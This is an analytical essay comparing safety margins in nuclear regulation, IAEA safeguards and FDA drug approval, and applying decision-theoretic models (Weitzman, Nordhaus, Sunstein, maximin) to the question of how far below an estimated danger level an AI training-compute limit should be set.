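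President Trump attacked both ideas in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He complained that the NRC had tried to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" while ignoring the drawbacks of doing so, and that it had relied on models that led it to require plants to protect against radiation below natural levels. He gave the NRC 18 months to issue final rules and told it to consider fixed limits in place of ALARA.

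In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to remove from its regulations the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The proposal would keep the basic dose limits, but workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below it. Other precautions would start at set doses. The agency would also judge certain accidents against a single figure of 10 rem instead of vaguer standards such as "well within" a limit.

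The best argument for the change is that "reasonably achievable" had no clear limit. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the NRC believes people had come to read the principle as requiring them to keep reducing doses beyond any sensible point. The agency considered clarifying the word "reasonable" instead but decided that the disputes would continue, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the clearer rules would mainly help companies designing small new reactors (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026).

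The scientific case is weaker. The NRC accepts that no agreed replacement for the linear model is ready, and Nuclear News reports that two large continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found that some cancer risks rise in proportion to dose even at low levels. The agency estimates that raising its limit for radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04% to 0.09%. This matches the linear model's prediction. A dose of 25 millirem a year for 70 years totals 1.75 rem, and at about five deaths per 10,000 people for each rem, the risk is roughly 0.09%.

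The expected savings are also small. The NRC estimates them at $9.53 million a year for the whole industry, which is at most about $100,000 per power reactor, assuming hospitals and other users save nothing. Amir Bahadori, a radiation specialist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses. Savings on new designs might be larger, but by the NRC's figures, ALARA accounts for very little of the cost of running existing plants.

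By early December 2026, the NRC had not published the final rule, which its timetable had listed for 23 November. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA in its own work. Nieh expected the wider overhaul to continue well into 2027, according to *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). Murphy also reported a complaint from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly by requiring the White House to review its rules, but Nieh denied this.

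Other parts of the overhaul rely more directly on evidence. A rule that the NRC completed in October lets companies seeking a licence use test data from reactors built for the Energy and War Departments (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Airlines won approval for longer flights over oceans in a similar way. The push to remove ALARA, by contrast, came from a president's deadline, and no new study had shown that low doses are harmless.

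### Eight kilograms of plutonium

A margin in a treaty is harder to change than one in national law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, to check that they are not diverting material to make bombs. Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA plans its work around a *significant quantity*, defined as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For uranium below 20%, which needs further enrichment before use in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

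The agency also sets a *detection time*, the longest that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly follow how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. But the IAEA estimates that a country could convert plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so even an inspection that discovers the diversion within a month might come too late to prevent this.

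Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, also argued that the IAEA's quantities were too high. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium* (1995), they called the figures outdated and technically wrong, and the NRDC wanted them cut to one-eighth. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the NRDC's estimates of how much material a simple fission bomb needs.

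| Explosive yield | Plutonium, low to high technical skill | Highly enriched uranium, low to high technical skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg to 1 kg | 8 kg to 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg to 3 kg | 16 kg to 5 kg |
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg |

A 20-kiloton bomb is about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. If these estimates are right, the IAEA's significant quantity includes no margin, because even an unskilled bomb maker needs less. The US Energy Department uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, though with different assumptions about the adversary.

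In the IAEA's defence, a significant quantity includes material lost while making the weapon, so it should be larger than the amount in the finished bomb. The IAEA also uses the figure as a goal for planning inspections, and a country that takes less still runs some risk of discovery. The IAEA's glossary says that safeguards deter countries through the risk of early detection. Its older inspection criteria were also cautious in assuming that any country might have the equipment to turn diverted material into a weapon.

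That defence is reasonable, but the chance of discovery falls quickly for smaller thefts. Suppose a plant's records are accurate enough for inspectors to detect a missing 8 kg nine times out of ten, with a false alarm in one check out of 20. If the errors follow a bell curve, inspectors using the same records would detect a missing 4 kg only about four times out of ten. At large plants the errors can exceed the significant quantity itself. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and a 1% error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors there need cameras, seals and frequent checks as well as accounts.

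Cost is the other reason for leaving the figures alone. Advisers recommended them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, yet they have lasted almost half a century. Moore calculates that if the figure for plutonium were halved, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent. The agency is chronically short of money, and its member countries would have to pay for the extra inspections and admit more inspectors, so any change becomes a political dispute. The drafters of an AI treaty should therefore not count on tightening a provisional number later, even if better evidence shows it is too high.

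A sharp line also encourages people to stop just short of it. Many companies designing new reactors want fuel enriched to slightly under 20%, which lets them avoid the stricter rules for highly enriched uranium. Ed Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, has warned that some of this material could also be useful for weapons.

The IAEA's most serious failure was in Iraq, which before 1991 ran much of its weapons programme at sites it had not declared. Inspectors were not counting material at those sites, so lower threshold quantities would not have solved the problem. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that gives it more information and wider access. Where that access lets inspectors conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, they can reduce some routine checks. The IAEA also exempts certain harmless uses, such as gram quantities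 of plutonium in instruments. Monitoring AI chips would involve the same choice between stricter checks at declared sites and wider access, because closer inspection of declared data centres would do little to find a secret one.

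## How do drug regulators weigh the harm of a bad drug against the harm of delay?

Drug regulators choose a safety margin twice. Before anyone has taken a new drug, they decide how far the first dose should be below the dose that harms animals. After the trials, they decide how strong the evidence must be before doctors may prescribe it. If regulators are too cautious, patients may die while they wait for a drug that works.

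### Choosing the first dose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) recommends a way to calculate the highest safe starting dose for the first healthy volunteers to take a new drug. Researchers first find the *no-effect dose* for each animal species they test, which is the highest dose that causes no significant increase in adverse effects.

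They then convert it to a human dose. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so researchers scale by body surface area instead of weight. They divide a rat's dose by 6.2, a monkey's by 3.1 and a dog's by 1.8. They use the lowest result unless one species is known to resemble humans more closely. Finally, they divide by a safety factor, normally ten.

Suppose the no-effect dose is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight in both rats and monkeys. The human equivalent is 50 ÷ 6.2 = 8.1 mg/kg based on the rats and 50 ÷ 3.1 = 16.1 mg/kg based on the monkeys. Researchers divide the lower figure by ten, which gives 0.81 mg/kg, or about 48 mg for a 60 kg adult.

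The factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and for effects such as headaches that animals cannot report. The FDA calls it a "historically accepted value" and expects researchers to change it when they have reason to. Researchers should use a larger factor if the harm is irreversible or comes without warning signs, if a small increase in dose makes it much worse, if the drug acts on a new target, or if animals are a poor guide to its effects in people. They can use a smaller one for a familiar class of drug whose side effects are mild and easy to monitor. By these criteria, advanced AI would need an unusually large factor, since nearly all the reasons for raising it apply.

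Food regulators traditionally use a safety factor of 100. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two FDA toxicologists, proposed it in 1954, and regulators later explained it as ten for differences between animals and people, multiplied by ten for differences among people. Neither ten came from a precise calculation. A wider margin makes sense for food because people eat it throughout their lives, including as children and when sick, whereas a first drug trial involves a few healthy adults under medical supervision.

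### The trial in which a 500-fold margin failed

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, a type of immune cell. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks, according to *TGN1412*, a review of the case. The usual method would have allowed a first human dose of 1.6 mg/kg, but the developer, TeGenero, chose 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

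On 13 March 2006, doctors in London gave the experimental drug TGN1412 to six healthy men within minutes of one another. All six soon had a violent immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

British investigators found nothing wrong with the drug's purity or preparation. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* describes an explanation that researchers proposed in 2010. The antibody activates T cells by attaching to a receptor called CD28. In humans, T cells that remain in the tissues after an old infection carry this receptor and release inflammatory chemicals when activated. The corresponding cells in monkeys lack the receptor. The safe dose in monkeys was therefore almost no guide to the danger in humans, even after TeGenero divided it by 500 instead of ten.

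European regulators responded with a different starting point for high-risk drugs, the *minimal anticipated biological effect level*. Researchers use human cells and other data to estimate the lowest dose that would have any effect in people. For TGN1412, the first dose produced a concentration in the blood about nine times the level at which half the receptors are occupied. The share of receptors occupied was therefore about

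9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%.

The dose would have had to be about 80 times lower to occupy only 10% of the receptors. Regulators also recommend treating one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next, which would probably have spared five of the six men in London. Other researchers later gave volunteers the same antibody, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, without a similar disaster.

A hepatitis drug called fialuridine had exposed the same weakness in 1993. Five patients died and two needed liver transplants, although tests in several species had shown no sign of the danger. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of dose-setting methods, attributes the difference to a protein that carries the drug into human mitochondria but is absent in the test animals.

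The FDA has recently taken steps to replace some animal tests with computer simulations and small devices containing human cells (Spencer Fane, *FDA Commissioner Year in Review*). In June 2026 it issued draft guidance on choosing the first doses given to humans (AABB, *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development*, 2026).

A cap on AI training could fail for the same reason TeGenero's safety margin did, because computation is only an indirect measure of danger. For example, if a catastrophe depends mainly on how many agents work together, a cap ten times lower may add little protection.

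### Approval as a choice between two errors

A regulator can approve a drug that does not work, the equivalent of a miss, or reject one that does, the equivalent of overreach. By custom, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective through luck. Researchers then recruit enough patients to keep the chance of overlooking an effective drug to about 10 or 20%.

For decades the FDA usually expected two successful trials. If their errors are independent, a useless drug passes both with a probability of

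0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625,

or one in 1,600.

The share of approved drugs that are useless depends on how many useless drugs companies test as well as on the threshold, so it can exceed 2.5%. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, each in one trial that detects 80% of effective drugs. If half the drugs work, 400 effective drugs and about 12 useless ones pass, so 3% of the successes are false. If only one in ten works, 80 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so 22% of the successes are false.

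The customary figures have little to do with patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in a working paper called *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, traced them to quality control in manufacturing, and asked which threshold would minimise total harm for each disease. Their formula is

expected harm = ½ × *c*₁ × (*Nα* + *n*) + ½ × *c*₂ × *N* × (*β* + *γn*).

Here *N* is the number of patients with the disease, and *n* is the number of volunteers in each of the trial's two groups. *α* is the chance of approving a useless drug, and *β* is the chance of rejecting an effective one. The factors of ½ come from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not.

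Montazerhodjat and Lo measured harm per person on a scale from zero to one, where one is death. They set *c*₁, the harm from taking a useless drug with side effects, at 0.07, based on American data about injuries from medical treatment. For *c*₂, the harm from going without an effective drug, they used the average severity of the disease. The last term covers delay, since each extra volunteer makes everyone wait slightly longer.

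| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best threshold | Volunteers in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this calculation, the FDA is much too strict about drugs for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient about drugs for milder ones. A conventional trial with a 2.5% threshold and a 10% chance of missing an effective drug would be ideal for a mild disease with about 17,500 patients. The published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives optimal thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

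The high figures depend on counting the entire burden of a disease as the harm of rejecting an effective drug. This treats every effective drug as a cure, although the trial is designed to detect a small improvement. If a drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the formula would give a best threshold of about 3.5%, close to the customary one. The analysis is a good argument for matching the threshold to the disease, but its exact numbers are less reliable.

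### Thalidomide and the cost of the law that followed

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey thought the safety data were inadequate and repeatedly asked for more until the company seeking approval withdrew its application. The FDA knew of 17 affected American children, whose mothers had mostly received samples from doctors or obtained the drug abroad.

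Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that new drugs work. But Kelsey had blocked thalidomide under an older law that required evidence only of safety, and thalidomide was an effective sedative. The strongest argument for the new law is therefore that it kept ineffective drugs off the market. After experts reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, the FDA eventually judged roughly 30% of them ineffective.

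The best-known estimate of the law's cost comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new products to predict how many new drugs there would have been without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. After subtracting what patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he concluded that the law harmed consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines would have.

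Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, possibly because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had also made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. Peltzman judged a drug's value largely by how much of it doctors prescribed, which is a poor measure if doctors cannot tell which drugs work.

A comparison with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s, helps to separate these causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and about threefold in Britain. American regulation therefore probably reduced innovation, though much of the fall would have happened anyway.

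### Why victims of delay are hard to see

A doctor can often connect an injury to a drug, and the patient can sue, speak to reporters or testify to Congress. When a patient dies while regulators review a useful drug, the records give the disease as the cause of death. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, delaying it needlessly for a year kills about 5,000 people, but even after approval, no family can show that their relative was one of them.

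Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a good one, even when the delay kills more people. AIDS in the 1980s was an exception because patients knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988, more than 1,000 people surrounded the FDA's headquarters to protest the delays.

People who would die because a limit held back medical AI would be equally hard to identify. But the victims of a future AI catastrophe also can't be identified until it happens, while companies that lose money because of a limit can complain immediately. Public pressure could therefore push AI regulators towards too little caution as easily as too much.

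### Ways to soften the choice

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant **accelerated approval** to drugs for serious diseases on the basis of a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials. The policy helped bring HIV drugs to patients years earlier.

Accelerated approval has a weaker record in cancer. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer uses that received it between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had confirmed longer survival or better quality of life for only 43%. Withdrawal can also be slow. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had given the FDA power to require that confirmatory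 trials start before approval.

Many drugs avoid that obligation. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were ordinary approvals for additional uses, also based on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

Under **compassionate use**, the FDA can let seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug outside a trial, and it grants about 99% of requests. The company must agree to supply the drug, and some refuse because stocks are short or because a death could damage their application for approval. The programme helps individual patients but cannot replace approval for everyone else with the disease.

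**Monitoring after approval.** Trials with a few thousand people often miss rare harms. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then it had caused an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Congress then gave the FDA more power to require studies after approval and told the agency to build a system to search medical records for signs of harm.

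The FDA can sometimes reverse itself much faster. In June 2025 it gave Sarepta Therapeutics a designation that would have let the company reuse safety data on its gene-delivery technology. It revoked the designation within weeks, after three patients died, according to BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions*. Withdrawing a drug limits the harm because patients can stop taking it, but a developer that has published an AI model's parameters cannot take back the copies.

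Regulators can also restrict how people use a drug instead of banning it. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy among patients. The drug later became an important treatment for a blood cancer.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

Some of the recent changes save time without accepting weaker evidence. In June 2026 the FDA clarified which manufacturing data a company needs before its first human trial, since some had been submitting more than necessary. The agency estimates in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that this can save 6 to 12 months. In June 2025 it began offering vouchers for one- to two-month reviews of drugs that serve national priorities. A year later it had awarded 22 vouchers and approved seven of the drugs, according to Turow's *FDA Leadership Upheaval*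 (2026). These faster reviews may give reviewers less chance to find problems.

Other changes alter the evidence regulators require. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced that one main trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval. Congress had allowed this since 1997. Robert Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals already rested most often on a single study.

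Without the supporting evidence, dropping the second trial would raise a useless drug's chance of passing from one in 1,600 to one in 40. The second trial also protects against practical failures. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* gives the example of a supply problem that has a 4% chance of ruining a trial's data. With two independent trials, the chance of losing both sets of data falls to 0.16%.

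In its revised draft guidance of June 2026, the FDA tries to replace that protection. A company with a single trial would need either strong supporting evidence or a "highly persuasive" result with some early supporting evidence, according to comments on the draft by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group. The FDA would also sometimes accept a threshold looser than 2.5%, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). But it warns that 2.5% may be too loose when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. That warning follows from the arithmetic above, in which the share of false successes rose from 3% to 22%.

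The FDA has gone further for rare diseases, which may have too few patients for a conventional trial. In February 2026 it proposed a way to approve individually designed treatments, such as gene editing, when randomised trials are not feasible. In October it announced a wider plan for more flexible reviews (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

It is unclear how much of this will last. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Turow warned that his successors could easily reverse policies that Makary had announced in articles and press releases instead of formal rules. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that some policies published in journals were not official, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. European regulators accept a single trial only if its results are exceptionally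 strong, and in September they argued against making a single trial a "rigid, default position". A company that wants to sell a drug worldwide may therefore still need two trials to satisfy the strictest regulators.

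## How large should a margin be when nobody knows where the danger begins?

Montazerhodjat and Lo set thresholds for drug approval by weighing the harm of each kind of error. The same method gives a safety margin for AI, although the inputs are far less certain. The model below is only an illustration. It uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured them.

### A formula for the best limit

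We can measure computation in powers of ten, so that 10^24 FLOP counts as 24 and 10^25 as 25. On this scale, *T* is the danger level and *x* is the limit. Nobody knows *T*, but people can describe their beliefs about it with a curve, *f*, which is highest at the levels they think most likely. The area under the curve to the left of *x*, written *F*(*x*), is the chance that the limit is above the danger level.

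Suppose that each extra power of ten that governments allow brings a benefit *b*, and that the world suffers a loss *C* if the limit passes *T*. The expected value of a limit is then

*bx* − *C* × *F*(*x*).

Raising the limit by a small step gains *b* times the step. It also adds *f*(*x*) times the step to the chance of catastrophe, at an expected cost of *C* × *f*(*x*) times the step. Gain and cost are equal where

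*f*(*x*) = *b*/*C*.

A bell-shaped curve has this height at two points, one on each side of its peak. Between them, each increase in the limit adds more expected harm than benefit, so the best limit is the lower point, provided that *C* is much larger than the benefits of the whole range of computation under discussion. Governments should therefore set the limit below their central estimate of the danger level, even if that estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

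If *f* is a normal distribution (the standard bell curve) with a spread, or standard deviation, of *σ* powers of ten, the distance from the central estimate down to the best limit is

*σ* × √(2 ln(*C* ÷ (*bσ*√(2π)))).

A spread of one means that people think there is about a two-in-three chance that the central estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth. With this spread, if the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefit of a tenfold increase in computation (*C*/*b* = 1,000), the distance is √(2 ln 399), or about 3.5 powers of ten.

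| Spread | *C*/*b* | Distance below the central estimate, in powers of ten | The limit as a fraction of the central estimate | Chance that the danger level is below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 1/2,900 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.7 | 1/520 | 1 in 300 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1/67 | 1 in 7,800 |

Better knowledge of where the danger begins can shrink a margin more than a much lower estimate of the stakes. Making the catastrophe ten times less bad raises the best limit less than sixfold, while halving the uncertainty about the danger level raises it about 43-fold and also makes it less likely that the limit is too high. This is because the uncertainty multiplies the whole margin, whereas the stakes affect it only through the square root of a logarithm. Companies that want looser limits might therefore gain more by paying for research into where the danger begins than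 by arguing that a catastrophe would be less bad, though the research could also show that the danger begins sooner than people thought.

With a spread of one and *C*/*b* of 1,000, MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would be the best limit if the central estimate of the danger level were about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Fatter tails

A bell curve assigns almost no probability to extreme surprises. With a standard deviation of one power of ten, the chance that the danger level is more than five powers of ten below the central estimate is about one in 3.5 million, and hardly anyone should be that confident about AI. If statisticians estimate the spread from only three or four observations, the bell curve is replaced by a *Student-t* curve, which looks similar in the middle but has much fatter tails. With three degrees of freedom (a measure of how much data supports the estimate), the chance of a danger level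 that far below the central estimate rises to about one in 130.

The best limit then falls from 3.5 to 7.4 powers of ten below the central estimate. Even at that distance, the chance of a miss is about one in 390, nearly ten times higher than under the bell curve. Halving the spread, which had the larger effect under the bell curve, now reduces the distance to 4.4 powers of ten, while cutting the stakes tenfold reduces it to 3.9.

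Evidence that rules out the far tail would help more than either, and experience provides some. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and no catastrophe followed, so a danger level thousands of times lower was implausible for the methods of that year. If people could rule out every danger level below 10^25, the best limit would be at least 10^25, however fat the tail had been before. Supporters of a lower cap can reply that this evidence goes out of date. If algorithmic progress stays at threefold a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will match one trained with 10^25 about two years earlier.

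### When the loss has no ceiling

So far *C* has been a fixed number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what follows if nobody can say how large the loss might be. He combined 22 studies of global warming, added feedbacks such as methane from thawing soil, and assumed that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20 °C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that their crudeness was a reason to take them more seriously.

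Weitzman's *dismal theorem* starts from the Student-t curve. Researchers have too few observations of extreme events to estimate the spread precisely, so the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size. Economists usually assume that people value an extra unit of consumption more the poorer they are, without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the model, this value grows exponentially with the size of the disaster. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power, so multiplying value by probability and adding up the results gives an infinite total. With more data, the exponential overtakes the power only at larger disasters, but the total is still infinite.

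Weitzman did not think societies should therefore pay an infinite price. He removed the infinity by introducing a parameter, *λ*, for how much consumption a society would trade for a lower risk of its own destruction. With a common assumption about risk aversion, a society should be willing to give up this share of its consumption to remove a catastrophe of probability *q*:

*qλ* ÷ (1 + *qλ*).

In Weitzman's example, *λ* is 1,000 and *q* is 0.5%, so the share is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. If *λ* is 100, the share is 33%. He thought we could know *λ* to within a factor of ten at best, so both answers are defensible.

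The economist William Nordhaus, Weitzman's main critic, objected first to the assumption that near-zero consumption would be infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagined an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumption, people should pay even if the chance of an impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus concluded that the harm must be extremely large but finite.

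Nordhaus then distinguished problems where rare events matter from problems where they dominate. Suppose officials decide how far from a geological fault people may build. If they plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, the answer might be 100 metres. In most cases the distance levels off as they plan for rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, no best policy exists. Nordhaus looked for signs of the second kind of problem in falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail was too thin to produce Weitzman's infinity unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. He added that Weitzman's theorem does not include policies, and that a best policy can exist even when the expected loss is infinite.

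Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the mathematical assumptions, and Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematics. But Nordhaus's data are little help with AI. All 188 countries survived, and each could trade with the rest of the world while it recovered, so we can't learn from their history how likely everyone is to die at once. Weitzman's practical point also still holds if the loss is capped, because the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the cap.

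In 2009 Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the few dangers besides climate change to which his theorem might apply. He guessed that climate change was worse, partly because the uncertainty about the other dangers is limited. For example, astronomers know how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations, which makes a disaster from modified crops less likely. Researchers have no comparable record for AI systems more capable than people.

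### Planning for the worst case

All this assumes that someone can draw the curve *f*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can do so for AI. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. Economists call this lack of measurable probabilities *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

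One rule for such cases is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can lead to silly choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would take the first, giving up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one.

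The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions: people cannot estimate the probabilities reliably, they care little for gains above what the safe option guarantees, the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. AI arguably meets all but the second, because people do care about the gains, which include cures for diseases. Sunstein makes this objection, and warns that officials who eliminate the worst case may also eliminate "miracles". A defender of maximin can reply, following the economist Jonathan Aldred, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Someone who thinks this about extinction will accept the rule despite the lost cures.

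Economists have also objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of disaster, while another guarantees misery slightly short of disaster. Maximin chooses the misery, which looks absurd. Sunstein replies that the example relies on probabilities, which by assumption nobody has. He gives more weight to the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often say, for instance, that a risk is between 1% and 5%, even if they cannot say more.

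A partial estimate of that kind is enough for *breakeven analysis*, in which officials ask how large a risk would have to be to justify a rule. In the margin model, when *C*/*b* is 1,000, allowing ten times more computation is a mistake if it adds more than about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Governments would only have to agree on whether the added risk is above or below that threshold, not on the whole curve.

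Maximin also needs probabilities to determine the size of a margin. A bell curve has no lowest point, so danger could begin below any limit governments set, and they would have to forbid all training. Philosophers avoid this by ignoring far-fetched threats. Hopster writes that people should not take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful". Officials then have to decide how unlikely a threat must be before they ignore it. If the spread is one power of ten, accepting a one in 100 chance that danger begins below the limit puts the limit 2.3 powers of ten below the central estimate. At one in 1,000 the distance is 3.1, and at one in a million it is 4.8. Officials would be choosing a cutoff instead of estimating the stakes, and the cutoff is no easier to defend.

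### The precautionary principle and its risks

Laws and treaties often address uncertain harm through the *precautionary principle*, which has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a weak one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, states a stronger one that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

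Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version of the principle and calls the strong one paralysing. Nearly every precaution creates risks of its own, so a principle that forbids all unproven risks also forbids the precautions. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead to more coal burning. In 2001, American officials were considering cutting the arsenic limit for drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which might have saved between five and 112 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close local water systems and send people to private wells containing even more arsenic. Sunstein argues that the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on one danger and overlook the others.

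Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the "dilemma objection" because critics find the weak version trivial and the strong version incoherent. He rejects several standard replies, such as ignoring improbable harms, which does not help if the precaution's own harms are probable enough to count. He thinks the best reply is proportionality, or matching the precaution to the size of the risk, but only if it is stated more exactly than its defenders usually state it.

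The margin formula is one way to state it. Harms that a limit causes gradually, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have cured, belong in *b*. Some people also fear that too little AI could leave the world exposed to a catastrophe of another kind, such as a pandemic that a better model would have helped to stop. Suppose that each extra power of ten of computation lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by *g*, and that it would be as bad as one caused by AI. The best limit is then where

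*f*(*x*) = *b*/*C* + *g*.

With a spread of one and *C*/*b* of 1,000, a *g* of 1% reduces the distance below the central estimate from 3.5 to 2.7 powers of ten, while a *g* of 0.1% reduces it only to about 3.3. Sunstein's objection can therefore shrink a margin considerably, but only if AI would prevent other catastrophes on the scale implied by a *g* of 1%.

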